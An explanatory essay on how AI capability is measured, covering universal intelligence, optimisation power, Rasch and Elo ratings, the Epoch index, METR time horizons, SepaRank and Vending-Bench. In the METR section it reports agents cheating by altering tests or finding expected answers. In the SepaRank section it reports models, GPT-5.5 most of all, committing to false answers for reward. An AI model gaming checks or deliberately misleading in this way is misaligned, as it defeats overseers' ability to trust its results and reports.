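A partial ranking would place one agent above another only if it did at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. No agent meets this condition against any other, because whenever two agents act differently at some point, one computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second from then on, and another does the reverse.

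Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. For a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. The predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so it can recover from a bad starting assumption. But an agent that expects an action to end in disaster will avoid that action, so it never finds out that the action was safe.

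Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that could be used to ban contrived ones. One proposal would admit only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. This requirement also would not exclude much. In the trap for AIXI, the other environments keep a thousandth of their old weight, which is equivalent to making each of their programs only about ten bits longer.

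A universal intelligence score is therefore meaningless unless the machine is named alongside it. But none of this proves that a reasonable machine would rank real agents badly.

### The AIQ test

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general method can find K(m). To confirm that a program is the shortest for its job, someone would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run for ever without any sign that they will.

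*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates the score by sampling. Legg and Veness generate random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and treat each program as an environment. An agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) is its average reward across these environments. The average needs no further weighting because choosing symbols at random already produces any given short program more often than any given long one.

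Legg and Veness had to make some practical compromises. They limit each environment program to 1,000 steps of computation per turn and discard any program that exceeds this. Rewards range from −100 to +100. They run each program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as they had expected, from worst to best: a random agent, one that simply tracks which action yields the most reward, three versions of Q-learning (a standard method of learning from rewards), and MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more elaborate model of the world takes longer to learn, but the others stayed in the same order. So which agent ranks as "more intelligent" can depend on the length of the test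 as well as the choice of machine.

Almost 40% of the usable programs produced by random typing had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found the very shortest environments uninteresting, and many of those with about 30 symbols incomprehensible. To get precise scores from fewer trials, they ran more tests on the kinds of program where an agent's rewards varied most, then corrected the average for the uneven sampling. When they tested one of the Q-learning agents, this method cut the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer to about 20% and moved much of the testing to programs of 20 to 40 symbols.

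Small changes to the BF machine, such as adding symbols or reordering outputs, made little difference to the results. That is mildly reassuring, but these are variations on one language, which Legg and Veness call a single data point. The results' agreement with expectations is also limited support, because the researchers thought they already knew how the learning algorithms they tested would rank. Comparing agents that experts disagree about would be a harder test of the measure.

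Legg and Veness also discuss an earlier experiment in which other researchers put people and a simple Q-learning program in the same small artificial environments. The people did no better than the program, so the abilities that let people run a shop or manage a laboratory gave them no visible advantage in this test. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments followed simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than humans.

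### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power needs no reference machine. It applies to one goal in one environment, and requires only a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst. If p is the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, the optimisation power is

−log₂ p bits

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, the best is worth 10 bits, since only 1 in 1,024 is that good. The 32nd best is worth 5 bits, since 32 of the 1,024 are at least that good. Each additional bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good. *Optimization* applies the idea to a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange its atoms would produce a working vehicle, so building even a mediocre car takes a huge number of bits.

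Counting outcomes in this way assumes that they would all be equally likely without the agent. If they are not, p becomes the probability of doing at least this well without the agent. Suppose there is a one-half chance of getting one of the 32 best outcomes without the agent. An agent that achieves the 32nd best has then exerted only 1 bit, although the result is the same.

### Without the agent

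The probabilities without the agent are the baseline, and choosing a baseline is difficult. For the office shop, it might be a closed shop, a program that sets prices at random or a human manager. The same profit would be worth a different number of bits against each. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposals, allows the baseline to be what happens if the agent either does not act or takes some default action. In the discussion below it, a reader objects that finding the right baseline is nearly the whole problem. For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and writing down the baseline probabilities requires already knowing how hard the goal is in each place.

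An observer's expectations don't work as a baseline because they already account for the agent's skill. A passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport expects to arrive, so she would score almost no bits for getting him there. To measure her contribution, he has to imagine the car turning at random while keeping his other beliefs about the city. This is fairly simple for a car but much harder for a company's pricing agent, because customers and competitors have already changed their behaviour in response to it.

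People also tend to set the zero point at whatever seems obvious to them. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, they give a machine no credit for a solution that a human sees at once, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people believed AI had made no progress.

### Luck and skill

An agent can reach a good outcome by luck. One that picks blindly among the 1,024 outcomes will hit the best one about once in 1,024 attempts and get 10 bits for it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore scores an action by the average number of bits over all the outcomes it might lead to. An agent that reliably achieves the 32nd-best outcome still scores 5. The blind agent averages about 1.4, which is awkward because an agent that adds nothing should presumably score zero.

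Legg and Hutter use a game to illustrate the role of luck. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. Any sensible player will have worked this out by the 13th note, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Universal intelligence still favours the sensible player because it averages over environments, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and games in which yes always wins the note have much shorter descriptions than this one.

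Averaging over possible outcomes requires knowing their probabilities. *Optimization* warns that an observer who knows less than the agent will underestimate the agent. A plan that looks like a gamble to the observer may be one the agent knows is almost certain to work. The clearest sign of this is that the agent keeps getting better results than the observer expects from its plans.

### How hard and how good

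Bits measure how hard an outcome is to reach, but they can be a poor guide to its value. The forum post *How to measure optimisation power* describes a hypothetical AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A reader replies with a problem in which half of all solutions have a value of at least 0.99 out of 1, so another 100 bits of optimisation could add at most 0.01.

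Bits also do not measure how hard the thinking is. Another reader compares subtracting two numbers with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. Any calculator can subtract, but no known method solves all such logical problems quickly. The two answers still get the same number of bits if a random guess is equally likely to be right in both cases.

An obvious remedy is to use utilities, numbers that measure how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. One action guarantees the 3. Another gives an even chance of 0 or 4, for an average of 2. The safe action has the higher average utility, but it scores only 0.58 bits, while the gamble averages 0.79.

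Utility scales, like temperature scales, have an arbitrary zero and unit, so a sound measure should give the same answer whichever zero and unit are used. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines one proposal that turns utilities into probabilities, and finds that doubling all the utilities doubles the measured number of bits, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed.

Another version measures every utility from the worst outcome, and takes the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This makes the utility scale's unit and zero point irrelevant, but the score then depends on which outcome is the worst. If outcomes worth 0, 5 and 10 are equally likely, achieving the 10 scores about 0.6 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the score to about 1.6 bits.

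The same researchers later proved that there is little room for a better version. They listed six conditions for a measure of how much an action optimises. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should not make the score jump. Changing the unit of utility should not affect the score, and neither should changing its zero point. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level should score zero, and one with higher expected utility should always score higher. Finally, if an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its score should be the average of theirs.

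Any measure that meets all six conditions is the gain in expected utility over the default, expressed in some unit. The unit can depend on the default probabilities and the agent's preferences, but not on what the agent did. People often call this an impossibility result, which is strictly true only for those who want the measure to do more than restate expected utility, as the researchers did. They regard the proof as only moderately strong evidence against such a measure, because a clever choice of unit might still reveal something new.

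One option is to drop the condition about coin tosses. Scott Garrabrant suggested finding the smallest shift in the default probabilities that would give an expected utility as high as the agent's. A version of this idea meets the other five conditions.

A more basic objection is to the rule that higher expected utility must always mean a higher score. Someone who only wants money might take a menial job, or might commit a robbery, get away with it and earn less. The rule gives the job the higher score, although the robbery was probably harder to carry out. Anyone who thinks the robber has shown more power to steer events wants a measure of difficulty, which utilities don't provide. For comparing agents by how well they achieve a goal, the rule seems right, and then expected utility on a stated scale is enough, without a measure in bits.

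Measures based only on rankings also work poorly for long tasks. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that a ranking of outcomes gives no natural way to add up optimisation over time. An evaluator who has only ranked a shop's days from best to worst can identify the worst day or a typical one, but cannot calculate a total for the year. The evaluator could add up daily profits in dollars, which is one reason to prefer profit as a measure where it captures the goal.

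### Learning efficiency and generality

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to judging intelligence by results. He argues that with enough built-in knowledge or training examples, developers can make a system as good as they like at a chosen task without making it any better at handling new ones. He defines intelligence instead as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. Roughly, his formula takes how far each task departs from what the system has met before, divides that by the knowledge and experience the system needed, and averages the results over many tasks.

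Two agents might each make $1,000 a month in the same shop, one after practising on ten simulated shops and the other after ten thousand. On Chollet's view, the first is far more intelligent, but the two are equally capable if capability means how well a system achieves a given goal. The difference in intelligence matters if the shop's owner opens a pharmacy, because the agent that needed less practice will probably adapt sooner.

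Legg and Hutter argue against including efficiency in the definition of intelligence. If a rat had human abilities, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But this example is about computing resources. Chollet's complaint is about knowledge and experience, where the two sides are closer, because universal intelligence already favours agents that learn an unfamiliar environment quickly.

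Like universal intelligence, Chollet's formula cannot be calculated exactly, because it defines knowledge, experience and difficulty in terms of program lengths. His practical substitute is ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that links them and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to need only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects. But an ARC score is still a success rate, and two systems with the same score may have had very different amounts of practice.

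*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, also judges agents by their results, but separates capability from generality, which universal intelligence merges into one number. It plots an agent's success rate against task difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's capability. The agent's generality depends on how steeply the curve falls, and is highest for an agent that succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and fails at everything harder.

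Suppose there are ten levels of difficulty and half the tasks at each level involve chess. A generalist solves every task on the five easiest levels and none on the harder ones. A chess specialist solves every chess task at all ten levels and no other tasks. Both have a capability of 5, but the generalist is much more general. An office that needs an assistant for mixed, fairly easy work should choose the generalist, and a chess club should choose the specialist. A single score combining capability and generality would not show which system suits which user. The method requires a common scale of difficulty for tasks as different as chess problems and tax returns.

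### What someone still has to choose

Under these definitions, to claim that one agent is more capable than another, an evaluator has to specify which environments count, what earns reward in them, how much early results count relative to late ones, and how long the agents have to learn. For optimisation power, the evaluator also has to specify what would have happened without the agent. Evaluators who agree on all of this can still rank the agents differently if they weight the environments differently, and no theorem determines the weights.

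Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge counts in proportion to how often agents meet it. Nobody has built such a machine, and its weights would not suit everyone. A shop owner and a software company, for example, give their agents different work, and each would reasonably ignore most of the challenges that matter to the other.

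An evaluator can leave the choice of weights to readers by publishing the score in each environment and the weights at which the ranking changes. In the example with the coin game, the maze and the card game, A leads if the coin game has more than 1.75 times the combined weight of the other two, and B leads if it has less. This threshold is the same on both machines, and readers can apply it to whatever work they have in mind.

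## Estimating ability from success on tasks of known difficulty

Nobody can test an agent in every computable environment, so evaluators give each system a list of tasks and record which ones it completes. The success rates are easy to misread when the lists differ, because an agent that passes 60% of an easy list may be weaker than one that passes 40% of a hard list. Educational testers have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. They solve it by estimating the difficulty of every question along with the ability of every pupil.

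### A task as an opponent

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. If a system has ability θ and a task has difficulty b, the chance that the system completes the task is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where e is about 2.718. A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. With one unit of ability to spare it succeeds 73% of the time, with two units 88%, and with three units 95%.

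The Rasch model is the Elo formula in different units. The Elo formula uses 10 where the Rasch model uses e, and it divides the rating gap by 400. Since 10 is about e^2.303, a gap of d Elo points equals 2.303 × d/400 Rasch units, so one Rasch unit is about 174 Elo points. The task takes the place of the opponent, with its difficulty as its rating, and a failure by the system counts as a win for the task. Evaluators fit abilities and difficulties to the recorded results in the same way that chess ratings are fitted to game results.

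The Rasch model assumes that all tasks separate strong systems from weak ones equally sharply. A more flexible version gives each task a slope, a:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

| Ability minus difficulty | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |

On a task with a steep slope, a small gain in ability turns probable failure into probable success. A shallow slope often means something besides ability affects the result, such as vague instructions or a faulty scoring program. When slopes differ, which task is harder can depend on the system's ability. The three tasks in the table have the same difficulty, but a weak system does best on the shallow one and a strong system does best on the steep one.

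### AGI-Elo and the Epoch Capabilities Index

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats each test case, such as a single image, question or driving scenario, as an opponent with an Elo-style rating. AI models and people play only against test cases. The paper applies this system to six datasets covering vision, language and action, with 7 to 20 models or humans on each. It converts whatever measure a dataset uses into a match score between 0 and 1. Every rating has a margin of uncertainty, so a result against a test case whose difficulty is still unclear counts for less.

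The ratings can be used to measure how far a model is from mastering a dataset. To have a 90% chance of solving the hardest test case, a model needs a rating 382 points above that test case's. For a 99% chance, its rating must be 798 points above it.

Sun and colleagues list as an advantage that a model loses more points for failing an easy test than for failing a hard one. This makes less difference than it seems to, because the model also gains more points for passing a hard test. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing an easy test and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. If it passes the easy test and fails the hard one, it gains 0.1 of the rating constant K and loses 0.1. If it fails the easy test and passes the hard one, it loses 0.9 of K and gains 0.9, so its rating is unchanged in both cases. When every model has attempted every test, a Rasch rating depends only on how many tests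 the model passed. Difficulty matters mainly when models have taken different tests.

Old and new AI models are often scored on different benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report results, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and few people run old models on new benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the formula with slopes to put models and benchmarks on one scale. It treats a whole benchmark as the opponent and uses the share of questions a model gets right as its chance of success.

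Suppose model P scores 50% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one, while model Q scores 88% and 50%. With both slopes at 1, these results fit abilities of 0 for P and 2 for Q, and difficulties of 0 for the old benchmark and 2 for the new one. Model R takes only the new benchmark and scores 88%, which gives it an ability of 4, four units above P. The formula predicts that R would score 98% on the old benchmark.

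Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives the model a score of 167 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two newer models led the index by November. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch puts frontier progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

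A lead of 17 points is hard to interpret because the index's zero and unit are set by convention. The formula also estimates difficulty from the AI systems' results, so the scale isn't tied to anything outside those results.

### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people need for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

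METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes successfully in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

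METR staff then choose a harness for the agent using a small set of practice tasks and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. They launch six independent runs on each task in a separate test set, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. The tasks have clear criteria for success, so software can score them. Staff also use language models and keywords to search for runs in which the agent cheated, and several people review the suspicious ones.

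The third step is to fit a curve to the results:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and s determines how quickly the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. This is the same as the formula with slopes, using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the agent instead of the task.

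Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original task suite. These two numbers determine the whole curve. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the slope s is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.405. A 16-hour task (960 minutes) is 1.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^(0.405 × 1.73)), or about 33%.

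So the curve predicts a one-in-three success rate on tasks more than three times as long as the horizon. The predicted rate rises just as gradually as tasks get shorter, and reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one of them may be far from 50%. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's page. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time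 on another third, and varies from run to run on the rest.

METR also requires that a task can't easily be split into independent parts. For example, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

### The latest horizons

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

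| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

These values come from a larger task suite than the original. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon has hardly changed from 289 minutes, but its 80% horizon has risen from 27 minutes to 49.

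How much better Opus 4.6 is than Opus 4.5 depends on the success rate a user needs. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 2.4 times as long as Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon is only 1.4 times as long. Opus 4.6's curve is flatter, and the two curves cross at a task length of around 15 minutes, where both predict about 91% success. On shorter tasks, Opus 4.5 has the higher predicted success rate. The confidence intervals are far too wide to conclude that Opus 4.5 is actually better on those tasks, but the crossing shows how the ranking of two models can depend on the success rate chosen, since a model with the longer horizon at 50% can have the shorter one at 95%.

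On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the previous suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

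That is about 110 days. In January, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old task suite had given 109 days since 2024, so changing the tasks alone made recent progress look about a fifth faster. METR has changed the tasks again since January, so the November figure doesn't necessarily mean that progress has slowed.

### Too few long tasks, and uncertain human times

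The January suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The original suite had 14 tasks that long. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon with the original suite and 2.3 times with the larger January suite. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

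Changing the tasks also changed some models' horizons much more than others. From the old suite to the new one, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the distribution of difficulty probably differs slightly between the old and new tasks.

The human times can be too long or too short. METR's professionals come to each task with little background, so someone who already knows the project would probably finish sooner. But METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who gave up or failed would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

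These corrections change the doubling time much less, by under 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would be too, and the growth rate would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length. This could happen if METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

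The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. There is good evidence that longer tasks are harder in general, since METR's 2025 post on measuring long tasks reports that the time experts take strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without this assumption, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

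The best models crossed most of that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. On the January suite, two 2023 versions of GPT-4 have horizons of about 3.5 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Some of this growth probably came from the measurement scale rather than from improvements in the models.

### How to score cheating

An agent cheats when it gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answers or altering the test. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

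The estimated horizon is lower if cheating runs count as failures, higher if they count as successes, and usually somewhere in between if they are left out. None of these options is clearly the right way to measure capability. An agent that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so scoring the run as a failure can confuse a tendency to cheat with a lack of ability. Scoring it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving it out is fair only if agents cheat as often on tasks they could have completed as on tasks they couldn't, which seems unlikely. For someone who wants to delegate real work, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, because the work still hasn't been done.

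The figures are so far apart partly because strong agents pass nearly every task in the suite. Suppose a system attempts 100 equally difficult tasks. Going from 50 passes to 51 raises its estimated rating by about 7 Elo points, but going from 98 to 99 raises it by about 122. If it passes all 100, no finite rating fits best, because a higher one always makes the results more probable. Rescoring a few runs can therefore change a strong agent's estimate greatly.

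Other suites are reaching the same limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what models can do without first writing out their reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the usual S-shaped curve fitted its results less well than before.

### SepaRank: models that write the test

It becomes difficult to keep adding harder tasks once the systems are better than the people who write and check the questions. In July 2026 Han and colleagues proposed SepaRank, in which the models write questions for each other and no outside judge decides the answers.

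One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Each of the other models in the round, the solvers, gives a probability that the committed answer is yes. The proposer's reward is the variance of those probabilities, so it is higher when the solvers disagree more. A solver's loss is the squared distance between its probability and the committed answer. If that answer is yes, a probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.01, 50% gives 0.25 and 10% gives 0.81. The final score gives equal weight to a model's results as proposer and as solver.

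In test theory terms, a good proposer writes a question with a steep slope and a difficulty in the middle of the group's range of ability. The reward also discourages some useless questions. If a proposer asks whether the number it is thinking of is even, sensible solvers all answer 50%, so their answers have zero variance and the proposer earns no reward. But a proposer can make a weak question more divisive by combining many small questions and asking whether all the answers are yes. Han and colleagues think this may be a legitimate way to create a harder challenge.

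Eleven models from five companies played ten games of 20 rounds. In each round, every model posed one problem, and five of the others answered it. In one version, the proposers wrote ordinary questions. In another, they wrote short computer programs, and the solvers had to predict each program's output. GPT-5.5 came first and GPT-5.4 second in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. Its average loss as a solver was 0.388, so it would have done better by answering 50% every time.

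SepaRank scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks. The correlation with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.95 for Winogrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, to 0.61 for GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics. With only 11 models, these figures are very uncertain. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.94, and from about zero to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.61. The models also ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and almost any reasonable test would rank models that far apart in roughly the same order. Telling two leading models apart is harder, and many models with adjacent ranks on the ordinary-question leaderboard were too close to separate.

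The cost of the experiment limited both the number of games and how much the models could reason. Every model ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and Han and colleagues suspect this is why Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did so badly. Both improved in a later run with reasoning turned on.

A more serious problem is that proposers can commit to false answers, and the rules reward them for it. In the program version, 87% of proposers' commitments matched what the program actually produced, but the false ones earned 2.4 times as much. The false commitments probably created disagreement between solvers who worked out the correct output and solvers who expected a trick. In the run with reasoning, one proposer asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". Another model responded to that proposer's unpredictability by answering 50%.

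GPT-5.5, the winner, was also the least honest proposer. Claude Opus 4.8 committed to the true output 97.5% of the time and usually added comments to its programs, many of them explaining the calculation to the solvers. It placed lower than its benchmark results would suggest. Some of the gap between the two models therefore reflects willingness to mislead, which is a propensity rather than an ability and might have changed if the models had been told to play purely for points.

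### Whether one number is enough

All these scales give each system one ability, or one horizon at each success rate. Charles Spearman found the classic evidence for doing this with people in 1904. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as if a common factor contributed to all of them. He called this factor general intelligence. Benchmarks show a similar pattern. Han and colleagues extracted the strongest common factor from their models' scores, and 13 benchmarks each correlated with it at between 0.72 and 0.95.

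Uneven success across types of work does not by itself contradict the assumption that each system has a single ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A single ability could explain those results if writing that code is harder. The assumption fails when each of two systems outperforms the other on a different kind of task, because one ability per system cannot predict both results. In Game Arena, for example, models' rankings in chess had almost no correlation with their rankings in poker.

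The benchmarks that agree closely are also similar in kind, since most consist of exam questions with known answers. A single number seems adequate for distinguishing this year's models from those of three years ago, but much less so for choosing between two current models for a particular job. METR found that time horizons in other fields showed similar exponential growth but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten.

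Even when ability scores rank AI systems correctly, the distances between the scores may mean little. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, one on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. For example, replacing every Rasch ability and difficulty x with eˣ gives a second scale, on which a formula based on ratios makes the same predictions as the original formula based on differences. Steady progress on the original scale becomes exponential progress on the second, and no record of passes and failures could show which scale is right.

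The index and the time horizon differ in a similar way. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rose 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. A straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's can therefore describe the same models.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR infers that about two years of historical progress now happen in one. That is sound if a year of progress means a fixed number of points, but the models' usefulness may not have grown twice as fast, since later points may be worth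 more or less than earlier ones. Outsiders are also limited in how well they can check the wider report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### From tidy tasks to untidy ones

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, they did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

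According to OpenAI's records of its own research, in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Placing each group at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's curve through the two points gives these rough horizons.

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
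|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The October 50% horizon is a small fraction of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend, but the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie well outside the two groups of tasks.

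Naam estimates a similar 80% horizon for OpenAI, about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. ECI scores would predict horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He concludes that the famous charts badly overstate both what AI can do in real research and how fast it is improving.

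His case about the level is strong. Part of the gap comes from the human completion times, since an expert who knows a project may finish up to ten times faster than the skilled newcomers METR hires, but that would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. His case about the rate is weaker because, according to iXBT, OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If staff hand over harder tasks each month, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' capability.

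METR's November tests included work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch, which produces the ECI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. The index may still rank those two models in the right order, but it doesn't show the level at which an employer would accept a model's work. An evaluator can find that level only by giving models the work.

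## Tests scored by results in realistic settings

Some evaluators give agents real work, or a close imitation of it, and score the results. They let an agent run a shop and check its bank balance, or give it a freelancer's brief and have people judge whether a client would accept the result. They don't have to estimate how difficult the tasks are, because the score already measures something an owner or client cares about.

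### A simulated year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a vending machine to run for a year. The agent bargains with suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. According to Epoch AI, this version is messier than the original Vending-Bench. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

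A run takes many millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, which is more than a model can process at once. When it reaches the limit, the agent has to continue from a summary of the earlier text, which may leave out a price it agreed to months before.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |

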